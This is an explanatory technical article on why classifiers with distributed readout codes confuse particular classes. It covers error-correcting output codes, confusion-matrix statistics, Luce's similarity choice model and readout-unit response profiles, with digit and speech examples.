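# Class-specific confusions in classifiers with distributed readout units

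## Readout units, codes and confusions

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may assign an image of a handwritten numeral to one of ten digits, or a letter in a word to one of about fifty speech sounds. Most neural-network classifiers work in three steps. The first layers turn the input into features, a list of numbers that describe it. An output layer turns the features into the activities of its readout units, the units whose activity decides the class. A decoder, which is a fixed rule, then turns those activities into a class. The classifier's errors are rarely spread evenly across pairs of classes. It may often mistake a 2 for a 3 but rarely for a 6. When every readout unit responds to several classes, no single unit explains such a confusion, and finding the reason requires working out which units respond similarly to both classes.

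In *NeuronSoup*, Kalia (2026) built a digit classifier whose steps are easy to follow. An existing image network, ResNet18, turns each picture from MNIST (a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits) into 512 numbers. Signals from those numbers travel through a pool of hidden neurons to ten output neurons, which add up the signals they receive. Of the 266 hidden neurons in use, 156 are shared by more than one path, but the readout is not shared, since each output neuron stands for one digit.

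### One unit per class, or several classes per unit

In a one-per-class code, each class has its own unit, and the classifier chooses the class whose unit is most active. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) describes a version small enough for a person to inspect connection by connection. Its 1,247 transistors connect 64 input nodes, one for each pixel of an 8 × 8 image, directly to 20 output nodes. Each digit's readout unit is a pair of output nodes, and the voltage difference between them is the digit's score. The circuit's answer is the digit with the largest score.

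In a distributed code, each unit stands for several classes, and the pattern over all the units identifies the class. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give each class a string of binary digits, called its codeword. The network learns one yes-or-no function for each position in the string. For a new input, the decoder picks the class whose codeword is closest to the network's output string. The codewords form the rows of the code matrix. This definition has hardly changed since, and in *HiER-BLS* (2026) each row is still a class and each column a binary subproblem.

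One reason to use such a code is to reduce the number of output units. A set of n two-valued units has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so four units are enough to distinguish ten digits. *Beyond one-hot encoding?* (2025) uses compact codes to label the parts of an image when there are many classes, because a separate output channel for each class takes up a lot of memory. A code can instead use extra units so that the class can still be identified when some of them are wrong. Dietterich and Bakiri found that long codes with well-separated codewords outperformed one-per-class outputs on a wide range of tasks.

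### A six-unit code for ten digits

Dietterich and Bakiri introduce the idea with a six-unit code for digits, in which each unit represents a feature that a person can check by eye. From left to right, the positions in a codeword stand for a vertical line, a horizontal line, a diagonal line, a closed curve, a curve open to the left and a curve open to the right.

| Digit | Codeword | Units that should be on |
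|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000100 | closed curve |
| 1 | 100000 | vertical line |
| 2 | 011010 | horizontal line, diagonal line, curve open to left |
| 3 | 000010 | curve open to left |
| 4 | 110000 | vertical line, horizontal line |
| 5 | 110010 | vertical line, horizontal line, curve open to left |
| 6 | 001101 | diagonal line, closed curve, curve open to right |
| 7 | 001000 | diagonal line |
| 8 | 000100 | closed curve |
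| 9 | 001100 | diagonal line, closed curve |

Each column of the table shows the classes for which one unit should be on. These are 1, 4 and 5 for the vertical-line unit, and 0, 6, 8 and 9 for the closed-curve unit. The last unit should be on only for 6, the only digit with a curve open to the right. The code is an illustration, and the table has no measured error rates because none of the eight data sets in the paper's experiments consists of digits.

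Suppose the six units produce the string 110001, which is not the codeword for any digit. The decoder counts the positions in which the string differs from each digit's codeword (the Hamming distance) and chooses the digit with the smallest count. Here it chooses the digit 4, whose codeword differs from the string only in the last position. The codewords for 1 and 5 differ in two positions, the codeword for 9 in five, and all the others in four.

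Real units rarely output exact 0s and 1s. *Beyond one-hot encoding?* describes two ways of handling this. Hard decoding rounds each activity at 0.5 and then looks for the nearest codeword, while soft decoding measures the straight-line distance from the raw activities to every codeword. For example, the activities 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.45 and 0.6 round to 110001, which is closest to the codeword for 4. If the fifth activity rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the string becomes 110011, which differs from the codeword for 5 in one position and from the codeword for 4 in two. Soft decoding also changes its answer when the fifth activity passes 0.5. The codewords for 4 and 5 differ only in that unit, so a small change in its activity can turn one answer into the other.

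Another common decoder uses inner products. *HiER-BLS* writes −1 in place of 0 and picks the class c whose codeword ω_c has the largest inner product with the output vector f. This agrees with choosing the nearest codeword, because the squared distance expands to

‖f − ω_c‖² = ‖f‖² − 2 f·ω_c + L,

where L is the number of units. The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the smallest distance goes with the largest inner product. The agreement fails if the codewords keep their 0s and contain different numbers of 1s, as they do in the table above. The string 110000 is exactly the codeword for 4, yet its inner product is 2 with the codeword for 4 and also 2 with the codeword for 5.

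Two rows of the table are identical. As printed in the journal, it gives the code 000100 for both 0 and 8, although according to the text every row is distinct. Both digits contain a closed curve and, according to the table, none of the other five shapes, and no unit counts the curves. If all six units hit their targets, the decoder receives the same six numbers for a 0 and an 8, so no decoding rule can separate them. The decoder can only break the tie at random or by always choosing the same digit. In a trained network the raw activities might still differ slightly, for instance if the two loops of an 8 drive the closed-curve unit harder than the single loop of a 0. A decoder fitted to the raw activities could make some use of that difference, but training tends to reduce it because both digits have the same target.

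### How a unit comes to serve several classes

In the six-unit code, the designer decides which classes a unit groups. NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds, was the pioneering case. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes its 26 output units. Of these, 21 stand for features of the sound, such as voicing, vowel height or the place in the mouth where the speaker forms it, and the other five encode stress and syllable boundaries. The decoder picks the phoneme whose codeword makes the smallest angle with the output.

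NETtalk's published code also contains a duplicate. The paper's appendix lists the same three features (voiced, velar, nasal) for the "ng" of "sing" and the "g" of "gin". This may well be a misprint, because *NetTalk Corpus*, the notes that accompany the training data, states that each phoneme has a distinct vector. The entry for "gin" looks like the faulty one, since its "g" is not nasal. Still, with a designed code, it is worth checking the code matrix for duplicate rows before looking for a subtler cause of confusions.

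When a network learns without labels, its units are grouped by class only after training, according to what they have come to respond to. Diehl and Cook (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, trained a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, on handwritten digits with no teaching signal. Their learning rule changes the strength of a connection according to the relative timing of pulses on its two sides. Units trained this way come to respond to common arrangements of ink, and the rule has no means of separating two digits that share an arrangement. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026) uses the same approach with 64 units to distinguish cars from background, and gives each trained unit the label of the class that excites it most on average. *Orientation detection for self-calibrating neuromorphic systems* adds a vote, in which the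 decoder averages the activity of all units with the same label and picks the label with the highest average.

A label of this kind leaves out the other classes that excite the unit. How much it leaves out depends partly on the number of units. Garg, Balafrej and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised local learning based on voltage-dependent synaptic plasticity*, simulated digit networks of different sizes and got 60% of digits right with 10 output neurons and over 88% with 500. They argue that larger networks can represent digits separately even when they share a part, such as the vertical line of 1 and 9. *SpiLinC* labels each neuron with the two classes that excite it most for speech, but with only one for digits.

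The errors caused by giving a cluster a single label are clearest in an example from outside image recognition. *Neuromorphic Online Clustering and Its Application to Spike Sorting* (2025) describes a system that sorts electrical pulses by the nerve cell that produced them, also without labels. In one of its tables, a single cluster took 539 pulses from cell 4 and 314 from cell 6. If the cluster is labelled as cell 4, its pulses from cell 4 are all classified correctly, but all 314 from cell 6 are errors, and these make up 94% of the pulses from cell 6 in the table.

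An output neuron can respond to several classes even when it is assigned to only one. *Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with a Calcium-based Hebbian Rule* (2025) describes a network with one or more output neurons for each digit, in which a teaching signal excites the correct neurons during training. A neuron trained for 2 fired more for twos on average, but some images of other digits made it fire more than some twos did. Similarities between digits are probably the cause. In *Recognizing intertwined patterns using a network of spiking pattern recognition platforms*, for example, an image of a 1 excites the neuron for 7 more than the neuron for 3.

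Digits that look nothing alike can also be confused. In a two-digit experiment with the calcium-based rule, the neuron for 0 could respond to images of 1 about 20 Hz faster than the neuron for 1 did. A 0 covers more pixels than a 1, so its neuron acquires more strong connections and can reach higher firing rates. Stopping the learning once a neuron fired fast enough brought the two neurons' firing rates into a similar range, but it also made the neuron for 1 respond more similarly to the two digits.

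The code matrix records only what each unit should do. A unit's response profile describes what it actually does, giving its mean activity for each class and the spread around that mean. For a pair of classes, the discriminability d′ summarizes the profile as the distance between the two mean responses divided by the spread within a class. A unit that averages 30 pulses for twos and 24 for threes, with a spread of 6 in each, has a d′ of 1, and its responses to the two digits overlap heavily. The responses of several units may also rise and fall together within a class, for instance when a thick pen excites them all at once. This is called shared variation, or noise correlation in neuroscience. It can make several units wrong about the same image, and Dietterich and Bakiri point out that redundant units help only as long as their errors are fairly independent.

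### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table of how often inputs of each true class end up in each class. As a small example, take a classifier that knows only 0, 1 and 8, uses their codewords from the six-unit code, and settles ties in favour of the lower digit. Its units are good but not perfect. Invented counts for 350 test images might look like this:

| True class | Assigned 0 | Assigned 1 | Assigned 8 |
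|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| 8 | 48 | 2 | 0 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, and every other cell is a confusion. The last column is empty because any string close to the codeword for 8 is just as close to the codeword for 0. The classifier gets 292 of the 350 images right, or 83%, but never recognises an 8. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) recommends dividing each row by its total and defines accuracy as the mean of the diagonal, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. Here the diagonal becomes 0.97, 0.98 and 0, with a mean of 0.65.

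The shape of a confusion matrix helps narrow down the cause of the errors. Before training, the analog circuit in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* assigned most test images to the digit 1. This fills a whole column and suggests that the score for 1 was too high for almost every image. After training, the matrix was nearly diagonal. Errors concentrated in isolated cells are more interesting. *Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation* (2025) reports that a classifier for six of the digits mistook 152 twos for threes and 28 threes for twos. The paper attributes this to shape, since both digits are open, curved lines with several bends. That is plausible, but resemblance is symmetric, so unless the test contained far more twos than threes, something else must make the errors more common in one direction.

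A high count in an off-diagonal cell of the confusion matrix may come from the units, the features or the data. The units may be the cause if the codewords for the two classes are close or the units' responses to the two classes overlap. The features may be the cause if the network has lost the difference between the classes before the readout. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the network's internal activities, can test for this. The data may be the cause if the images are ambiguous or the labels are wrong.

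One cell can have more than one of these causes. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that NETtalk commonly confused the "th" sounds of "thesis" and "these". The code looks like one cause, because the two codewords differ only in voicing. The input was also limited, because the network received only seven letters at a time, with the letter to pronounce in the middle. When that letter is the "t", the three letters to its right are "h", "e" and "s" in both words. The spellings first differ one letter later, outside the window, so no readout unit could have distinguished the two sounds except through clues from the preceding word.

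## Measuring which classes are confused

It helps to check that a confusion is real and measure its size before looking for its cause. This requires only the classifier's decisions, so the procedure is the same for distributed and one-per-class codes. Two small digit classifiers, each with one output per digit, serve as examples. One is Kalia's network of shared neurons. The other, from *Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation*, turns the strokes of an image into a graph and picks the digit whose stored graph needs the fewest changes to match it.

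### From counts to rates

The test images should not have been used to train the classifier or to make any choice about its design. A network fits its training images, including some of the odd ones, so it makes fewer errors on them than on new images, and perhaps different ones. Kalia trained on 2,000 images from the training part of MNIST and tested on 1,000 from the test part, 100 for each digit. The graph-based classifier learned six of the digits from five or six samples of each writing style, and its test used 5,467 other images.

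A confusion matrix needs a separate column for images that get no answer, or those images are left out of the counts. The graph-based classifier could not process ten of its test images, and its published class sizes add up to 5,457, ten short of the full set. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) gave missed responses a separate category in their confusion matrices. Their human observers failed to answer in 1.2% of trials.

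Dividing a count by its row total gives the fraction of a digit's images that received a particular answer, while dividing it by its column total gives the fraction of images with that answer that were actually that digit. The graph-based classifier assigned 152 twos to 3, which is 16% of the twos. Its published precision implies that it assigned about 1,097 images to 3, so twos made up 14% of those. The column figure matters to someone who sees only the answer "3", but it changes with the mix of digits in the test, so the row figure describes the classifier better.

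### How far to trust a cell

Kalia's network assigned 14 of the 100 fives to 3. Another 100 fives would probably give a different count. For a share p of n images, the Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.14 and n = 100, it runs from 8.5% to 22%. The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) gives 7% to 21%, which is close enough here, but it gives an empty cell an interval of zero width. An empty cell isn't proof that a confusion never happens.

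| Confusion | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalia, 7 assigned to 4 | 16 of 100 | 16% | 10% to 24% |
| Kalia, 5 assigned to 3 | 14 of 100 | 14% | 8.5% to 22% |
| Any empty cell with 100 images | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| The same 14% with 1,000 images | 140 of 1,000 | 14% | 12% to 16% |
| Graph-based, 2 assigned to 3 | 152 of 948 | 16.0% | 13.8% to 18.5% |
| Graph-based, 3 assigned to 2 | 28 of 983 | 2.8% | 2.0% to 4.1% |

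The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes about four times as many images. MNIST's test set has ten times as many images as Kalia used.

A ten-class confusion matrix has 90 off-diagonal cells, and people tend to look at the largest. That cell is often large partly by chance, so its rate is likely to fall in a new test. Widening the intervals to allow for all 90 cells gives a range of about 6% to 30% for the fives. If there are enough images, a better method is to find the worst pairs in one half of the test set and measure their rates in the other half.

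These intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test images. Training is also random, and a second network with different starting weights may make different errors, so it helps to train several networks from different random seeds and give the mean and range for each cell. The counts shouldn't be added together, though, because five networks tested on the same 100 fives still give results for only 100 different images. Geirhos and colleagues tested each trained network on seven different sets of images, so their ranges show how much the choice of images matters for one network, but not how much the results would change with a new training run. Kalia reports only one evolved network, so it is unclear whether a second run of the evolutionary search would produce the same confusion of 5 with 3.

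Ranking the pairs makes sense only after that. Kalia's two largest reported cells contain 16 and 14 errors, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 12 percentage points, so we can't tell which confusion is worse. Both cells do stand out, though, because the network's 141 errors average 1.6 per cell.

The ranking also depends on how the two directions of a confusion are combined. *CNN-based Image Models Verify a Hypothesis that The Writers of Cuneiform Texts* (2025) adds the two counts and uses the sum as the similarity of the two classes. This is a reasonable way to find pairs that need attention, but it gives 24 errors in one direction the same score as 12 in each, and a larger class gets a higher score just for having more images. Adding the row rates instead corrects for class size but still hides the direction.

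### Confusions that run mostly one way

The graph-based classifier mistook twos for threes almost six times as often as threes for twos. The test contained 948 twos and 983 threes, so class size does not explain the difference, and the two intervals are far apart. The classifier was also more likely to mistake sevens for ones than the reverse. It labeled 118 of 990 sevens (12%) as ones, but misclassified only 35 of 997 ones in total, so it labeled at most 3.5% of ones as sevens.

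The classifier may lean towards 3 because of how it compares graphs. Each stored graph holds a range for every numerical property, such as the length of a stroke. A value inside the range adds no penalty, and a value outside adds a larger penalty the further it lies from the range. Odd-looking images of other digits can therefore be mistaken for a digit with wide ranges, while some images of a digit with narrow ranges are misclassified. The paper attributes the poor recognition of twos (60% correct) to the many ways people write them, which its few samples did not cover. That would cause twos to be misread as other digits without causing threes to be misread as twos.

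Ties go to the digit with the more complex graph. One of the two stored graphs for 2 is as complex as the graph for 3, with seven nodes and six edges, and the other is more complex. The tie rule therefore never selects 3 over 2, so it does not cause the confusion.

### Separating similarity from response bias

A lopsided confusion mixes two things: how alike the classes are to the classifier, and how readily it gives each answer whatever the input. Psychologists call the latter response bias. They met the same problem when people misread letters, and many of them used a model that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce developed in 1959 and 1963, the similarity choice model. It gives the probability of answer j when the true class is i as

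P(j|i) = b_j s_ij / Σ_k b_k s_ik.

Here b_j is the bias towards answer j, and s_ij is the similarity of classes i and j. Similarity is the same in both directions, and each class has a similarity of 1 to itself. In the model, the strength of answer j is b_j s_ij, and each answer's probability is its share of the total strength.

Write P_ij for P(j|i). Dividing an error rate by the correct rate in the same row removes the sum:

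P_ij / P_ii = (b_j / b_i) s_ij and P_ji / P_jj = (b_i / b_j) s_ij.

Multiplying these two ratios cancels the biases, and dividing the first by the second cancels the similarity. Taking square roots gives

s_ij = √(P_ij P_ji / P_ii P_jj) and b_j / b_i = √(P_ij P_jj / P_ji P_ii).

Suppose a classifier assigns 12% of class i to j and 3% of class j to i, and classifies 85% of i and 95% of j correctly. The similarity is √(0.0036 / 0.8075), or about 0.067. The bias ratio is √(0.114 / 0.0255), or about 2.1 in favour of j. Under the model, removing this bias would leave about one error for every 15 correct answers in each direction.

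For 2 and 3 in the graph-based classifier, the formulas give a similarity of 0.093 and a bias of 2.9 towards 3. Among the images it labelled 2 or 3, the classifier got 21% of the twos and 3% of the threes wrong. Under the model, both error rates would be about 8.5% if the biases were equal. The row totals cancel in both formulas, so raw counts give the same results as rates, and doubling the number of twos in the test set would not change the estimates on average.

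The bias ratio measures how lopsided a confusion is but does not identify the cause, which need not be the decoder. In the six-unit digit code, the codewords for 9 and 7 differ only in the closed-curve unit. Suppose that unit misses the closed curve in 10% of nines and mistakenly responds to 2% of sevens, while the other units are perfect. The classifier then assigns 10% of nines to 7 and 2% of sevens to 9. The formula gives a bias of 2.3 towards 7, although the decoder treats all the codewords alike.

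### Where the choice model fails

The choice model's reputation comes from experiments on letter recognition. Keren and Baggen (1981), in *Recognition models of alphanumeric characters*, describe a 1971 experiment in which Townsend showed six observers letters for a fraction of a second. The choice model matched their confusions better than two rival models did, and later studies agreed. Keren and Baggen were more skeptical of this evidence. For 26 letters the model has 350 adjustable numbers to account for 676 cells, so a close fit is not surprising. For ten digits it has 54, against 90 error rates that are free to vary. For a single pair of classes it always fits exactly, so the calculations for 2 and 3 above describe the data but cannot test the model.

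A test needs at least three classes. If the bias is 2.9 from 2 to 3 and 2 from 3 to 7, it has to be 5.8 from 2 to 7. In terms of the error rates, going round any three classes in either direction must give the same product:

P_ij P_jk P_ki = P_ik P_kj P_ji.

This property is called quasi-symmetry. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of quasi-symmetry. Anyone with a full confusion matrix can run the same check before relying on the biases.

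Empty cells cause trouble sooner. If the classifier makes 24 errors in one direction and none in the other, the formula gives a similarity of zero, while the simple sum gives 24. Keren and Baggen report that one group of researchers replaced the zeros with adjustable values and fitted them along with everything else. A zero on the diagonal is worse because the formula then divides by zero. In the earlier example with 0, 1 and 8, the classifier never answered 8, so the similarity of 0 and 8 becomes zero divided by zero, although the readout cannot tell these two digits apart.

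The model also cannot fit a pair of classes that are confused too often. In one of the letter experiments that Keren and Baggen discuss, observers took an M for an H in 39% of trials and recognized it in only 11%. A strong bias towards H could produce that on its own. But if P_ij P_ji is larger than P_ii P_jj, the similarity is above 1, which would mean that two different letters are more alike than a letter is to itself.

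Bias and similarity may not be separate. In the same letter data, Keren and Baggen found a correlation of −0.73 between a letter's bias and its average similarity to the other letters. The biases also differed between experiments that used the same alphabet. Keren and Baggen suggest that the bias may be only an error term that makes the similarities symmetric. In their own model, an observer can miss features or wrongly add them. People take E for F more often than F for E, and a missed stroke would explain this without any preference for the letter F. The closed-curve unit works in the same way.

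Some evidence favours a real bias, at least within individual observers. *Revealing the influence of bias in a letter acuity identification task* (2023) found that individual people kept the same favourite letters across letter sizes. There were ten letters to choose from, so even use would give each letter 10% of responses, but the average shares ranged from 4% to 20%.

Payoffs allow a more direct test, because rewarding certain answers should change the biases but not the similarities. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), two students sorted sounds into eight levels of loudness, with and without such payoffs. The choice model fitted poorly, especially with the payoffs. However, the tested version put extra constraints on the similarities, and slightly different constraints fitted well, so the poor fit is weaker evidence against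 the choice model in general.

In image networks, bias can depend heavily on the quality of the input. Geirhos and colleagues added noise to pictures from 16 categories and measured the entropy of the networks' answers, which is 4 bits when a network uses all the categories equally and 0 when it always gives the same one. Under strong noise, the entropy for AlexNet and GoogLeNet fell almost to 0 because they answered "bottle" to nearly everything. The favourite category usually changed with the network and the kind of distortion, and it did not simply follow the frequencies in the training data. A bias measured on clean images may therefore be a poor guide to the bias on noisy ones. Entropy is a good measure of this collapse, but it can easily miss a bias toward one class in a pair. The graph-based classifier's answers, for example, have an entropy of about 2.54 bits out of a possible 2.58.

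The similarity between two classes can also change when the set of classes does. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* used the choice model to estimate how far apart lines of different lengths seemed to observers, and the distances shrank as the number of lengths to identify grew. *Modeling the Effects of Choice-Set Size on the Processing of Letters* (2004) found that readers gain less from a shorter list of possible letters than the choice model predicts. Comparing the similarity of 2 and 3 in the six-digit classifier with their similarity in a ten-digit one would therefore be unwise.

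### Grouping the classes

Ten classes make 45 pairs and 26 letters make 325, so one may want to sort the classes into groups. One way is to remove the diagonal of the confusion matrix, rescale each row to add up to 1, and use a clustering program to merge the two classes with the most similar rows, then the next most similar, and so on. This groups classes that are mistaken for the same other classes, even if the classifier never confuses them with each other.

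Another way is to treat the matrix as a graph. Each class is a point, and each pair has a link whose strength is its similarity or the average of its two error rates. Dropping the weak links leaves separate groups. These groups can be misleading, because two classes that are each confused with a third may rarely be confused with each other. In the letter data that Keren and Baggen discuss, observers took A for R in 22% of trials and R for P in 11%, but A for P in only 2%. A graph that keeps every link above 5% would still put all three letters in one group. Similarly, Kalia lists 2 and 7, 3 and 5, and 4 and 7 as the pairs where errors concentrate. Linking them puts 2 and 4 in the same group, though that pair is not on the list. Requiring every pair within a group to be similar prevents such chains but produces more and smaller groups.

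When errors are sparse, any grouping of classes is unreliable. Without its two largest cells, Kalia's matrix has 111 errors across 88 cells. If these fell at random, three or four cells would still hold at least four errors. A graph that kept every cell with at least four errors would then contain several links due to chance, and a single false link can join two groups. To see which groups are reliable, one can resample the test set with replacement, keeping its size the same, and group the classes again. After a few hundred rounds, the share of rounds in which two classes fall in the same group shows how reliable their link is. Networks trained from other seeds should go through the same check.

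A more accurate classifier makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer errors to group. The safest solution is to use more test images. If the classifier gives a score for every class, the runner-up on correctly classified images adds information that the confusion matrix omits, though even a frequent runner-up is not an error. Blurring the images or adding noise will produce plenty of errors, but these may differ from the errors the classifier makes on clean images, as the answer "bottle" shows.

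## Finding what each readout unit responds to

Explaining why a classifier confuses two particular classes requires checking which classes activate each readout unit. A trained unit's responses can differ from its target in the code matrix, and a unit trained without labels has no target.

### Building a response profile

Run labelled test images through the network, store every readout unit's activity for every image, and sort the values by true class. The mean and standard deviation for each class make up the unit's response profile. Images that the classifier got wrong should stay in, because they show what the units do when a confusion happens. The profile then goes next to the unit's column in the code matrix. For the closed-curve unit of the six-unit digit code, an invented profile might look like this:

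| Digit | Target | Mean activity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The unit departs furthest from its target on fours, perhaps because some people close the top of a 4. Its d′, calculated using the root mean square of the two classes' spreads, is 1.6 between 4 and 9 but 3.9 between 7 and 9. Errors on nines are still the bigger problem, because missing the closed curve turns the codeword for 9 into the codeword for 7. Falsely detecting a closed curve in a 4 changes its codeword to 110100, which is still closer to the codeword for 4 than to that of any other digit.

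The mean and spread for 9 also don't show whether the responses fall into separate groups. The table's values would be the same if the unit's activity were about 0.9 for nine-tenths of the nines and about 0 for the rest, which have open loops. If the responses to 7 and 9 followed bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 3.9 would mean errors on fewer than 3% of images, but in this example the unit misses the loop in 10% of nines. A plot with one point per image, scattered at random along the second axis so that the points don't overlap, makes such a split visible.

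A profile also depends on which images went into it. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, sets out rules for reading neurons in a language model for computer code, and most of them carry over to digits. Wilam first records how the inputs are chosen, then expresses each neuron's response in multiples of its own spread on ordinary inputs. This puts a neuron that varies by tenths on the same scale as one that varies by tens. Finally, Wilam draws the inputs a second time and treats the disagreement between the two profiles as noise. With a digit classifier, one can split the test images in half and compute the profile in each half. Shuffling the class labels is another check, because any differences between classes that remain are due to chance. For comparing two digits, though, d′ is a better scale than the spread on ordinary inputs, because that spread grows with the differences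 between classes being measured.

The profile lists classes without showing what in the images excites the unit. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, trained a digit network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. For each hidden unit, they took the difference between the average of the training images that activated it and the average of those that did not, which showed where ink mattered. The same method works for readout units. But the profile is still needed because an average blends its classes, and the closed-curve unit's average would probably show a blurred ring whether or not it included fours.

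The images that leave a unit inactive deserve as much attention as those that activate it, because inactivity is also part of the codeword in a distributed code. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in monkey visual cortex that some features excite and others suppress, so the images that excite such a neuron most show only half of what it encodes.

### The second-best class

People often shorten a profile to a name, such as "the 9 unit". One common score for how strongly a unit prefers its best class A is

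(μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A),

where μ_A is its mean response to A and μ_¬A its mean response to everything else. Take a unit that averages 10 for nines, 9 for fours and 0 for the other eight digits. Its mean over the nine digits other than 9 is 1, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82, which looks very selective. If the spread within each class is 3, however, d′ between 4 and 9 is only a third. The average over the other classes buries the one that matters. The gap between the best and second-best classes is a more useful summary.

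*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading it can be to name a unit after the images that activate it most. The paper studied AlexNet, an early image network with 1,000 classes. Of the 60 images that most activated one hidden unit, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, and the unit's selectivity score was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the Monarch images, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs.

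Part of that figure comes from the number of classes. Fewer than one image in 500 showed a Monarch, so even if only 1% of the other images passed the threshold, they would outnumber the Monarch images almost six to one. This problem is milder in a classifier of the ten digits. Still, as Gale and colleagues suggest, the unit probably responded to some feature more common in Monarchs than in other classes, and other images with that feature also activated it.

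A classifier can also do well without units that strongly prefer one class. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalized class selectivity during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. A unit's profile therefore can't show how much the classifier relies on that unit. Measuring this requires an experiment that disturbs the unit.

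If the readout units are hard to interpret, the layer before them may be easier. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks on ten artificial classes. Some networks had one output unit per class, and others had a distributed code of 50 output units with 25 on for each class. A hidden unit counted as selective only if its responses to one class were all higher, or all lower, than its responses to everything else. Up to a tenth of the hidden units usually passed this test with the distributed code, but very few did with the one-per-class code. The paper suggests that networks develop selective units when the output does not supply them. But the members of each artificial class shared a block of bits, and the selective units disappeared when noise erased about 40% of that block. Handwritten digits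 vary a lot, so they may produce fewer selective units.

### Why lookalikes excite the same unit

Before any squashing function, a unit with weights w and bias b turns an image's features h into the activity w·h + b. Write h_a and h_b for the mean features of classes a and b. The bias cancels, so the mean responses to the two classes differ by

|w·(h_a − h_b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h_a − h_b‖.

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when w points along the line between the two means. If the earlier layers produce similar features for two classes, every unit responds similarly to both unless its weights are large.

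Large weights do not solve the problem, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has two features, with means of (6, 2) for fours, (6, 3) for nines and (1, 0) for ones. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1, averages 5.2 for fours, 6.0 for nines and 0.6 for ones. Its responses to 4 and 9 differ by 0.8, and no unit with weights of length 1 could make them differ by more than 1. Doubling the weights doubles the difference to 1.6, but it also doubles the spread within each class. If the spread was 1 to begin with, d′ is 0.8 both before and after. In general,

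d′ = |w·(h_a − h_b)| / √(wᵀΣw),

where the matrix Σ describes how the features vary within a class. Multiplying w by any number leaves d′ unchanged.

Changing the direction of the weights does help. If the spread is the same in every direction, weights of (0, 1) raise d′ between classes 4 and 9 to 1, but reduce the difference between classes 4 and 1 from 4.6 to 2. This trade-off is common in units that serve several classes, because the direction that best separates one pair is rarely the best for another.

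The bound works in only one direction, because two classes with very different features can still excite a unit equally if the difference between their means is at right angles to w. The bound applies to activities before squashing, since a squashing function can make the mean responses differ just because one class varies more than the other.

Some evidence suggests that lookalike digits share features. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) examines a digit classifier in which 1 and 9 share several learned prototypes, or recurring image parts, with 7. During training, the network first learned to separate 7 from 2 and 6, which differ from it more clearly, and only later from 1 and 9. Training with labels can gradually shift a unit's weights towards difficult distinctions like these.

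### Units that get their labels after training

Diehl and Cook's spiking network is a well-known early example of learning without labels. The network receives each image for about a third of a second, as pulses from 784 input neurons, one per pixel. Whenever a learning neuron fires, it triggers an inhibitory partner that suppresses all the other learning neurons. A neuron that fires often also becomes harder to excite, which makes it easier for others to fire. Through this competition, different neurons come to respond to different images, and each neuron's weights come to resemble a typical digit.

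After training, Diehl and Cook froze the weights, ran the training images through the network again, and labelled each neuron with the digit it responded to most strongly. They classified each new image by choosing the label whose neurons fired most on average.

| Learning neurons | Accuracy on the MNIST test set |
|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% |
| 400 | 87.0% |
| 1,600 | 91.9% |
| 6,400 | 95.0% |

The larger networks also trained for longer, so size may not explain the whole gain. In 2015, 95% was a strong result for a spiking network trained without labels, though networks trained with labels and then converted to spiking ones had already reached 99.1%.

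On the 10,000 test images, the largest network mistook a 4 for a 9 about 57 times, a 7 for a 9 about 40 times and a 7 for a 2 about 26 times. These three confusions account for a quarter of its roughly 500 errors. Many of the sevens misread as nines had a horizontal stroke through the middle, and often they differed from a typical 9 only in that this stroke did not connect to the top one. Neurons with weights shaped like a 9 therefore fired for them as well.

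When the network was right, about 16 of its 17 pulses came from neurons with the correct label. When it was wrong, only about 3 pulses came from those neurons and about 12 came from neurons with other labels. The typical error was therefore far from a tie, unless several labels shared those 12 pulses.

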